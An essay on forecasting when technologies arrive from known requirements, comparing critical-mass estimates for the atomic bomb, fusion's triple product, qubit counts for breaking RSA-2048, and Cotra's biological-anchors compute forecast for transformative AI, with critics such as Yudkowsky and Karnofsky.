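When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of uranium, too many neutrons escape through the surface for the chain reaction to keep going. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, the reaction multiplies until the lump blows itself apart. The bomb designers of 1940 needed nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium.

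Rudolf Peierls, a German physicist working in England, published a theory of critical mass in 1939. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into his formulas because physicists had only rough values for the constants. A few months later his colleague Otto Frisch asked him what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, worked out an answer for the British government:

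1. They assumed that each nucleus presents fast neutrons with a target of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. Physicists call this the fission cross-section.
2. With targets of that size, a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres on average before it splits a nucleus.
3. The critical radius of a sphere is about 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
4. A uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

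Frisch and Peierls suggested about one kilogram for a bomb. But nobody had measured the cross-section for fast neutrons, and the true value is about an eighth of what they assumed. This error had a large effect because the critical radius is proportional to the distance a neutron travels, and the mass grows as the cube of the radius. Some of their other simplifications made the answer too high, which partly cancelled the error. The critical mass of a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, roughly 80 times their calculated critical mass. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the estimate far too low but the analysis fundamentally sound.

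### Three dates for the first bomb

Frisch and Peierls gave no date, but the MAUD Committee (1941), the British committee that followed up their work, gave one in July 1941. It put the requirement at about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) and passed on an estimate from the chemical company ICI that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943, assuming no major and entirely unforeseen difficulty arose.

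American scientists were more cautious. In May 1941, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of the Uranium Committee* advised that bombs "can hardly be anticipated before 1945". In November, the National Academy of Sciences (1941) estimated that the government might have a significant number of bombs within three or four years, between late 1944 and late 1945, if it spent "all possible effort" on them.

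The United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945. The MAUD date was about a year and a half too early, and the test fell within the Academy's window. The May report had also estimated that physicists might produce a controlled chain reaction within 18 months, given enough support. Fermi's team produced one on 2 December 1942, about two weeks after the 18 months ended. They slowed the neutrons with graphite, which the committee had thought less promising than beryllium or heavy water.

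The Academy got the date right with only a rough estimate of the requirement. Its November report put the mass of uranium-235 between 2 and 100 kilograms, because the cross-section was still uncertain. The bomb's date wasn't very sensitive to this fiftyfold range, because nearly all of the wait was for the factory. The MAUD Committee planned one that would produce a kilogram a day. At that rate, its 11-kilogram bomb would take 11 days of production, and the 64 kilograms of enriched uranium in the bomb dropped on Hiroshima would take 64. Underestimating the requirement almost sixfold would have delayed the bomb by less than two months, provided the factory worked.

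In the waiting-time formula, supply grows by a steady percentage each year, but the supply of uranium-235 was practically zero until the separation plants opened.

The Academy's cost estimate was much worse. Its committee expected a separation plant to cost $50–100 million and everything else about $30 million. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, cost nearly $2 billion. The committee was also wrong about how engineers would separate the uranium. It considered centrifuges and diffusion through porous barriers adequate, but the project dropped centrifuges, had years of trouble with the barriers, and used giant electromagnets for the last stage of enrichment. The project also built reactors to make plutonium, a second bomb material.

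Errors like these would normally ruin a schedule. They didn't ruin this one because the government, unusually, made the "all possible effort" that the forecast depended on. It spent about fifteen times the committee's highest estimate and tried several methods at once.

Some of the MAUD Committee's error came from the project's late start. The committee warned in its report that any considerable delay in deciding to go ahead would delay the bomb by the same amount, and the US Army didn't take over the work until the summer of 1942.

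### The first Soviet bomb

After Hiroshima, American officials wanted to know when the Soviet Union would have its own bomb. This should have been an easier question, because forecasters knew that a bomb worked, how much material it needed and how long the first one had taken. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects the forecasts of generals, scientists and politicians. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces those of the CIA and the intelligence office that became part of it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

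| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 1952–1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe | 1946 | about 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
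| Physicist Arthur Compton | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

All of these dates were too late. Time's *International Heads Up* has a better forecast, quoting American scientists soon after Hiroshima as saying that other countries should be able to build bombs in two to five years. But even that forecast was about what any capable country could do.

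Steury observes that the CIA's estimates of when the Soviets would have an atomic bomb became more precise but less accurate over time, moving from a range of 1950–1953 towards 1953. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the CIA told President Truman that it was only "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb by mid-1950. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, found that analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date three days before Truman announced the Soviet test, and more than three weeks after the test itself.

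The analysts' main mistake was in judging the Soviet uranium supply. Gordin reports that a trust under Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. CIA analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and concluded that the shortage would slow the Soviet bomb programme. The shortage did slow it, but Soviet engineers learned to use low-grade ore and found more of it.

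The analysts had evidence of this. From late 1946 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal from ore. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, while the United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. That was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts noted that the Soviet ore reserves they had estimated couldn't support a programme of that size, and they trusted their estimate.

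They also misjudged Soviet progress. In June 1947 they assumed that the Soviet Union had at most one small reactor, which put it where the United States had been in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months later, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". In fact the first Soviet reactor had started up on 25 December 1946. With that starting date, the same method would have given late July 1949, about a month before the Soviet test.

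The match is this close partly by luck, since the Soviets had spies in the Manhattan Project but less uranium than the Americans. Gordin thinks the physicists who guessed five or six years were lucky too. They thought the hard part was the physics, which Soviet scientists could do well. Groves thought the hard part was industry, and shortages of uranium and equipment did slow the Soviets most. But he didn't allow for how ruthlessly Stalin would put the bomb ahead of everything else in a ruined economy.

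Gordin also points out that forecasters seldom specified what they meant by having a bomb. It could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or building a stockpile. "Five years" was a popular forecast in 1945 and still was in 1948.

### What a fusion reactor requires

A fusion reactor would get energy by joining light nuclei instead of splitting heavy ones. The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only at temperatures above about 100 million degrees. At that heat the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. No solid container could hold it, so most designs confine it with magnetic fields.

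In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the confinement has to be. The modern version of his argument asks when the plasma can keep itself hot:

1. Two nuclei have to meet in order to fuse, so the heating from fusion grows as the square of the density, *n*. Each reaction leaves an energy *E* in the plasma, carried by a helium nucleus. The heating in each cubic metre is *n*²*RE*/4, where *R* measures how readily nuclei fuse at a given temperature.
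2. The plasma holds an amount of heat equal to 3*nT*, where *T* is its temperature in units of energy. If this heat leaks out over a confinement time *τ*, the loss is 3*nT*/*τ*.
3. The plasma stays hot without outside help when the heating is at least as large as the loss. Rearranging and multiplying both sides by *T* gives the condition:

***n* × *T* × *τ* ≥ 12*T*² / (*RE*)**

The left side is the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The right side depends only on temperature and is lowest at about 160 million degrees, where the triple product has to reach roughly 3 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre. A plasma at that temperature with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds.

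This requirement was more reliable than the one for the bomb because physicists had already measured how readily the nuclei fuse. It has changed little since.

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the best-known early forecast of controlled fusion in August 1955, when he presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy controllably within two decades, by 1975, and he did not make this conditional on funding.

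But forecasters who knew Lawson's criterion still couldn't tell which machines would meet it, because they couldn't calculate how long a given machine would hold its heat. In the 1950s physicists hoped that particles would leak across a magnetic field only by colliding with one another, a slow process whose rate they could calculate. Real plasmas bent, kinked and broke up within a tiny fraction of a second, and even calmer ones lost heat through turbulence much faster than collisions could explain. In January 1958 British scientists announced that their machine ZETA had probably achieved fusion. A few months later they found that instabilities in the plasma had produced most of the neutrons they had detected.

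### The trend that stopped

Soviet physicists made the breakthrough in 1968 with the tokamak, a ring-shaped machine in which a strong current through the plasma helps to confine it. Over the next thirty years, tokamaks raised the triple product more than ten-thousandfold, doubling it about every two years. By the late 1990s, the Japanese tokamak JT-60U had come within about a factor of two of the requirement, using a plasma of plain deuterium.

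Someone applying the waiting-time formula in 1998 would have seen one doubling left and forecast success in about two years. A quarter-century later, no tokamak had beaten JT-60U's record. Much of the earlier progress had come from building larger machines, since heat takes longer to escape from a larger plasma. The next one, the international reactor ITER, was too expensive for any single country to want to build. The trend had depended on steeply rising spending, and it stopped when governments stopped paying for bigger machines.

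### Were the fusion forecasts conditional?

People who defend the fusion forecasts usually cite a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. It projected when a demonstration power plant would run at each of five levels of funding: 1990 with the greatest useful effort, 1993, 1998 and 2005 with three slower programmes, and never with the lowest level. Spending rose for a few years and then fell, and by the mid-1990s it was below even the lowest level in the plan. On this view the planners were right, because they had predicted that so little funding would never produce a plant.

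Nobody can show whether the planners were right or wrong about 1990 or 2005, because the condition for those dates was never met. The best test is how the funded parts of the programme performed. In 1976 the United States started building a large tokamak, TFTR, which was supposed to produce as much fusion power as was used to heat it. At its best, in 1994, it produced a little over a quarter as much. Its European rival JET reached about two-thirds in 1997.

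One reason was that a tokamak holds its heat worse the harder it is heated, which physicists discovered only in the early 1980s, after the plan was made. A German team then found by accident a way of running the machine that roughly doubled the confinement time, recovering part of the loss. More money in 1976 would probably have led to both discoveries sooner, but it wouldn't have made the planners' assumptions about confinement correct.

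ITER is also evidence against the defence, though weaker. Its members signed the agreement to build it in 2006 and expected to start it up in 2016. They have spent many billions of euros, and their 2024 schedule has research starting in 2034 and the use of deuterium–tritium fuel in 2039. Poor management and the division of the work among seven partners caused some of this delay, so it isn't all due to the difficulty of the physics.

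More funding would very likely have brought fusion earlier, but the 1976 dates were probably too early even with full funding. They were also no use as forecasts without an estimate of how likely the funding was. If the planners had been 80% sure of meeting the 1998 date with full funding, but had seen only a 20% chance of getting that funding, their plan would have implied a 16% chance of both getting the funding and meeting the date.

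In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California produced the first controlled fusion reaction to release more energy than went into the fuel's container. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to crush a pellet of fuel, and the fusion released 3.15 megajoules. This was roughly what Bhabha had predicted, 47 years after his deadline. By 2025 the facility had produced more than four times the laser energy. The lasers still took around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, and as of 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity. In January 2026 the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems was installing the magnets of a tokamak, SPARC, which it planned to switch on in 2027.

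### How breaking a code turns into a number of qubits

RSA, a widely used encryption system, is secure because nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to find the two prime factors of a very large number. In RSA-2048 that number has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered that a quantum computer could find the factors efficiently.

Shor's algorithm needs only about a thousand perfect qubits to break RSA-2048, but real qubits are noisy. Forecasters often assume that one operation in 1,000 goes wrong, which is about what good hardware achieves. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, so a machine without error correction would almost certainly get the wrong answer.

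Error correction solves this by spreading the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across a patch of many physical qubits. The machine keeps checking whether neighbouring qubits agree, without reading the information itself, and uses the disagreements to work out where errors have occurred. A wider patch can survive more errors at once, and its failure rate falls exponentially with its width. That makes it possible to calculate how many physical qubits the whole computation needs. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, noisy qubits, did it like this:

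1. One run takes about 12 hours and uses up to 1,600 logical qubits, with a round of checks every microsecond. That gives about 7 × 10¹³ occasions on which a logical qubit could fail.
2. For a run to have a 93% chance of avoiding any such failure, the chance on each occasion must be no more than one in 10¹⁵.
3. If one physical operation in 1,000 goes wrong, a patch of 1,352 physical qubits is reliable enough. Logical qubits that are only storing information can be packed more tightly, at 430 physical qubits each.
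4. The 1,280 logical qubits in storage then need 550,400 physical ones, and the 131 in active use need 177,112. A workspace for the operations takes another 170,352.

Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, rounds the total of 897,864 up to a million. The algorithm needs about nine runs on average, so breaking one key would take around five days.

### A requirement that keeps falling

Six years earlier, Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, had estimated the requirement at 20 million qubits. Both estimates assumed the same error rate, speed and flat grid of qubits, so the whole reduction, by a factor of more than 20, came from better theory. Gidney (2025) used a new way of doing the arithmetic approximately, a denser way of storing idle qubits, and a way of preparing the quantum states consumed by the hardest operations that needs fewer resources.

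The new arithmetic also overturned what Gidney describes as a widespread assumption, that factoring an *n*-bit number requires at least *n* logical qubits. Nobody had proved this, and in 2024 three French researchers found a method that needs only slightly more than half as many. People had mistaken a limit of the designs they knew for a limit on all designs, as Newcomb had with flying machines.

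Estimates in 2026 fall far below a million qubits, but only by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 qubits would be enough, running for about a month. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues object that this chip would have to connect each qubit to ten others, some of them far away, and that nobody has an efficient way to decode its errors. They think a larger machine with simple connections may well be easier to build.

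*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest figures. Its main estimate is 22,593 qubits, and a version that takes about eight days instead of three would need 21,188. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits. These are designed so that one of the two main kinds of error almost never happens. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years without an error of that kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If a qubit went only an hour without one, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

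| Estimate | Physical qubits for RSA-2048 | Time | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | under 1 million | under a week | flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | many long-range connections, 0.1% errors |
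| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits with one kind of error almost absent |

Only the first three rows are directly comparable. They show the requirement falling about a thousandfold in 13 years, or by a factor of 1.7 a year. A falling requirement brings the date closer just as a growing supply does, so the two rates multiply in the waiting-time formula:

**years to arrival = log(requirement / present supply) / log(yearly growth factor of supply × yearly shrinkage factor of requirement)**

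Suppose a technology needs 10,000 times the present supply of some resource, and the supply doubles every year. If the requirement is fixed, the wait is 13.3 years. If the requirement shrinks by a factor of 1.7 each year, the wait is about 7.5 years. Anyone who treated the 2012 figure as permanent would have put the date much too late. The computation needed for a given level of AI performance has also been falling.

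It would be just as risky to assume that the number of qubits required will keep falling. Gidney wrote in 2025 that he saw no way to cut it by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the hardware. So far he has been right. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) keeps his hardware model and still uses a million qubits, though it shortens the computation to 2.66 days. With about three million qubits, the computation would take 16 hours.

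Forecasters may also stop hearing about new reductions. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, found that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break the elliptic-curve encryption that protects Bitcoin, and do so within minutes. They kept the design secret so that attackers couldn't use it, and published a mathematical proof that they had it. The secrecy didn't achieve much, because an independent group published a design in June that needs similar resources, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

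None of these calculations gives a date. Gidney supports phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and banning it after 2035 because he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow, not because he expects a big enough quantum computer by 2030.

### When a known requirement gives a good date

*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written some months before the first test, gave dates for two kinds of bomb. These two forecasts come close to a controlled experiment. The gun-type bomb fired one piece of uranium into another. Its designers were so sure of the physics that they saw no need for a full test and were only waiting for enough uranium. Groves expected the bomb around 1 August 1945, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August.

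The other bomb worked by implosion, using explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Groves had hoped to have it by late spring, but wrote that scientific difficulties had ended those hopes. His staff then solved the problems faster than he expected and tested an implosion bomb on 16 July, before the gun-type bomb was ready. Groves had the same budget and access to secrets for both forecasts, but he was accurate to within a week about the gun-type bomb, which only needed more material, and unreliable about the implosion bomb, which still needed a discovery.

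For decades, fusion forecasters knew the triple product they needed, but each new machine was also an experiment to find out how plasma behaves.

Even when no new discovery is needed, the forecaster has to know what the builders have and how much they are willing to spend. The Academy's scientists could make a good forecast in 1941 because they were advising the government that would pay for the bomb. The CIA's analysts made worse forecasts, even though they knew much more about bombs, because they knew much less about the people building one.

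Quantum computing meets some of these conditions. The theory of error correction is well established, and small experiments have confirmed that larger patches of qubits make fewer errors. But nobody has built a machine with hundreds of thousands of good qubits, and one that size may have problems that small chips don't. No government has publicly promised to pay whatever it costs. A forecaster in 2026 can say how large a machine would be enough with today's methods, and should expect that number to be an overestimate. The forecaster still has to guess how quickly anyone will build it.

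## Estimating how much computation transformative AI needs

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI, learns by guessing at examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that the next guess is better. This process, called training, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Forecasters count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took around 10²³ FLOP to train. If forecasters knew how many FLOP it takes to train transformative AI, they could use that number as physicists used critical mass for the atomic bomb. They have no theory of intelligence from which to calculate it, so they have usually estimated it from the brain.

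The roboticist Hans Moravec used an estimate of the brain's computation to forecast human-level AI in *Mind Children* (1988), and Yudkowsky retells the forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec estimated how much computing the retina does, scaled that up to the whole brain, and arrived at about 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to be that fast by around 2010, and human-level AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed on time, but human-level AI did not follow. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a brain and left out the computation needed to train one. Yudkowsky points out that this mistake was much less obvious then, because most AI programs of the 1980s had no training phase that required much computation.

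### Six ways to count what a brain cost

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated the cost of training instead. She asked when a developer would be able to afford to train a single AI model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. Nobody knew how much computation this would take with the methods of 2020, so she first estimated it using six biological comparisons, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

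The lifetime anchor bases its estimate on the computation a human brain does while growing up. A brain does perhaps 10¹⁵ operations per second, and people take about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach their most productive age. This gives a total of 10²⁴ FLOP, only about ten times what it took to train AlphaStar, a 2019 program that played the video game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold because AI systems learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of reading.

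Even 10²⁷ seemed too low to her. AI companies could nearly have afforded that much computation already, and if it were enough, one of them would probably have built transformative AI or at least be making a fortune from something close to it. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's level and gave less weight to everything from there up to 10²⁷, which moved the median to 10²⁸.

The evolution anchor estimates the total computation done by all nervous systems since neurons first evolved, roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons together do perhaps 10,000 operations per second, and that 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

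Between these extremes are three neural network anchors, on which she put most of the weight. They assume a model that does 10¹⁶ operations for every second of experience. That is ten times her estimate for the brain, because human engineers seldom match nature's efficiency. The training cost is then:

**training FLOP = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons**

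A "lesson" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Cotra calls its length the effective horizon. Feedback comes almost at once for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that is learning to run a company. From the behaviour of existing models, she estimated the number of lessons at about 1,700 × *P*⁰·⁸, where *P* is the number of parameters.

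For the medium-horizon anchor, the sum goes like this:

1. A model of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
2. It would therefore need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ lessons.
3. Each lesson lasts around nine hours, or 32,000 seconds.
4. 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ is about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra used ranges for these factors instead of single values, and her median was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴. Lessons last about half a minute in the short-horizon anchor and about a year in the long-horizon anchor.

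The last anchor comes from the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, which limits how much evolution could adjust in shaping the brain. Perhaps AI needs only about as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with training examples that each last years. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse genome is about the same size as a human one. By the same reasoning, a few million dollars should have been enough to train an AI that learns new video games as quickly as people do, and nobody had made one.

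| Anchor | Median requirement, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | no estimate | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgement. She regarded the long horizon as the cautious default, because evolution selected people for learning new skills over whole lifetimes, and an AI might have to practise on the same timescale. But she could think of several ways to shorten the training. People can (for example) praise or correct a model long before the final result is in, or train it on short steps of reasoning and then chain the steps together. Some researchers told her that learning to predict what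 comes next would take nearly all the computation, and that longer-range skills would need very little more. She treated the medium horizon as a compromise between these views.

### When developers could afford it

The supply side needed three more forecasts, which Epoch AI summarises in a guide to Cotra's report:

- **Price.** The cost of a given amount of computation halves every 2.5 years, and stops falling after it has dropped a millionfold.
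- **Spending.** After a burst of growth up to 2025, the budget of the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- **Algorithms.** Better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, up to a limit.

As yearly growth factors, these are about 1.3, 1.4 and 1.3. Multiplied together, they give yearly growth of about 2.5 times in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The middle of Cotra's range of requirements is around 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3. At 2.5 times a year, the waiting-time formula gives 12 / log₁₀(2.5), or about 30 years, which puts transformative AI at about 2050.

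The full model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. The short calculation comes close to the full model's result partly by luck, because it leaves out both the early burst of spending and the later ceilings. Cotra rounded her median to 2050 to avoid looking too precise.

### How the growth forecasts turned out

In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare the growth that forecasters had assumed with actual growth since 2020. He focused on Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model, but most of the comparison applies to both models. The blogger Scott Alexander drew on it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), where he asks how a forecast with such good premises could be about twenty years too late.

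| Yearly growth factor | Assumed by Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6 | 10.7 |

The 2.8 follows from the other two figures in its column. The assumed total of 3.6 is higher than the long-run 2.5, presumably because it covers the years when Cotra expected spending to grow fastest. She and Davidson were close on spending and prices, so they roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for developers running each training job for longer, but most of the error was in their forecasts of algorithmic progress.

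Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude if it increases by a factor of 3.6 a year, and about 12 years if it increases by a factor of 10.7. If Cotra had correctly forecast only algorithmic progress, her forecast would have had effective compute growing by a factor of about 8.3 a year and taking 13 years to grow that much. If she had correctly forecast only the growth in physical computation, it would have taken 18 years.

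Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six programs from 2012 to 2019 until each was as good as AlexNet, the winner of a famous contest in 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved every 16 months, and efficiency had grown by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the improvements already made. Later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task's difficulty, and the hardest tasks have the most room for improvement.

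However, the study accounts for only part of the error. Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had found, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark but can't directly improve the efficiency of training a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Her assumption was sensible but wrong. If she had used their figure of 1.7 unchanged, the twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years instead of 22. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model, and that many readers would want to change her estimate.

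The growth rate matters more than the choice of anchor. The next table starts from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and shows when steady growth would reach the median of each anchor.

| Anchor | At 3.6 times a year | At 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
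| All of evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the measured rate, the lifetime and evolution anchors give dates about 13 years apart, although their compute requirements differ by a factor of ten trillion. Alexander similarly notes that dropping every anchor except the medium horizon hardly changes Cotra's result. The later dates in the right-hand column are probably too early, because spending can't keep growing at the recent rate once a training run costs a noticeable share of a country's income.

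Crox also put the measured values into Davidson's model and got AGI in about 2030. Davidson had started from Cotra's framework and added AI that speeds up AI research, which by Alexander's account brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. A rough calculation explains most of the further 13-year change. Growth of 10.7 times a year instead of 3.6 cuts a wait to 54% of its length, so the 23 years from 2020 to 2043 become about 12, and the date becomes 2032. Powerful AI would also start helping with research sooner, which plausibly accounts for the remaining two years.

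Alexander takes some comfort from this, since the 2020 model agrees with forecasts made in 2026 once one or two inputs are corrected. That agreement doesn't show that either is right, because AGI hasn't arrived and many of the new forecasters watch the same trends in computation. Anyone using the model in 2020 would also have needed to know the right rate of algorithmic progress, and the best evidence at the time pointed to a much lower one.

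### Two critics who looked at the inputs

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law would continue. Moore's Law is the long-running trend for chips to hold more transistors, which makes computation cheaper. On this view, if computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, computers will eventually be able to do anything, even re-run the evolution of animals, so the anchors add little.

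Cheaper chips turned out to matter less than Nostalgebraist thought, because companies spent more and algorithms improved quickly. But he also remarked in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on one paper about image classifiers, and that the forecast's author admitted she had hardly looked into the subject. Alexander considers him right in spirit. A model with dozens of inputs can depend mostly on one or two of them, and Nostalgebraist had noticed the one that turned out to be wrong.

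Marius Hobbhahn made the more useful criticism for anyone building such a model. He thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single numbers for the rates at which computing prices fell and algorithms improved, even though it gave the computation requirement a very wide probability distribution.

The measurements support his view. A forecaster who thought in 2020 that algorithms might improve by 1.3 to 3 times a year would have estimated a wait of 13 to 22 years for the same requirement, and would have given early dates much more probability. Cotra's model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

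### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought better inputs wouldn't help. He wrote *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* as a series of imaginary conversations, so he invented the replies that Moravec and Open Philanthropy give in it. He argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power it takes to make one at any given level of knowledge. Only the first of these has a graph, and it can't be used to find a date without the other two.

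The third is the amount of computation AGI requires, which on this view can't be estimated from biology because it depends on the method. Anyone who knew which method would work, and how computation produces intelligence in practice, would already know most of what it takes to build AGI, and by then the forecast would no longer be needed.

He compares the anchors to a forecast based on energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year computers could first draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently.

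This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because forecasters have a reason to measure AI in FLOP that they don't have for watts. Since about 2020, more training computation has made language models better at prediction in a very regular way, while more electricity doesn't make a program cleverer. Forecasters still can't tell from this how many FLOP will be enough, and Cotra had only the brain as a guide to that number.

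Yudkowsky also argued that any estimate based on current methods would predictably be too high. Around 2006, he recalls, someone on the internet calculated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations to produce the human brain, and concluded that AGI was far off. That was a reasonable estimate for someone who knew no better way to make a mind than to repeat evolution. After neural networks arrived, the estimate fell by about ten orders of magnitude. Researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation because finding them is rewarded, so he expected more such drops well before 2050.

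Cotra's model did allow for better algorithms, but as a steady discount. Yudkowsky proposed a test of that idea. If algorithms only halve the cost of a fixed result every two or three years, then old methods with a little more computation should match new ones:

- Researchers should be able to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with about twice the computation but without the Transformer, the 2017 network design that GPT-2 uses, or any later technique.
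- They should be able to play Go at a professional level with the techniques of 2006 and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players in 2016 and 2017.

He clearly thought neither would work. In 2006, researchers could train networks only a few layers deep, and bigger networks performed hardly any better. The team that won a 2007 prize for predicting film ratings combined 107 models, because nobody had a reliable way to turn that much extra computation into one better model. Multiplying the computation by 16, or even by a million, might not have produced anything close to AlphaGo.

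An old method may need only a few times more computation than a new one for an easy task, but for a hard task it may need a trillion times more, or fail with any amount. There is therefore no single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which is also the problem with the AlexNet study. Cotra partly recognised this by distinguishing steady improvement from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible, but she based her dates on steady improvement. The corrected forecast has the same problem, because the measured factor of 3.0 is an average over particular models and tasks.

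### What his critics answered

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of Yudkowsky's criticism targeted assumptions the report explicitly doesn't make. The report doesn't assume that developers will build transformative AI by training one gigantic model with 2020 methods. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific complaints he had heard about the method but still found it useful for setting limits on the date.

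The argument for an upper limit assumes that training an enormous network would produce transformative AI, and that someone will be able to pay for it by the 2050s. A cheaper method, such as the unknown one Yudkowsky has in mind, could then only make transformative AI arrive earlier.

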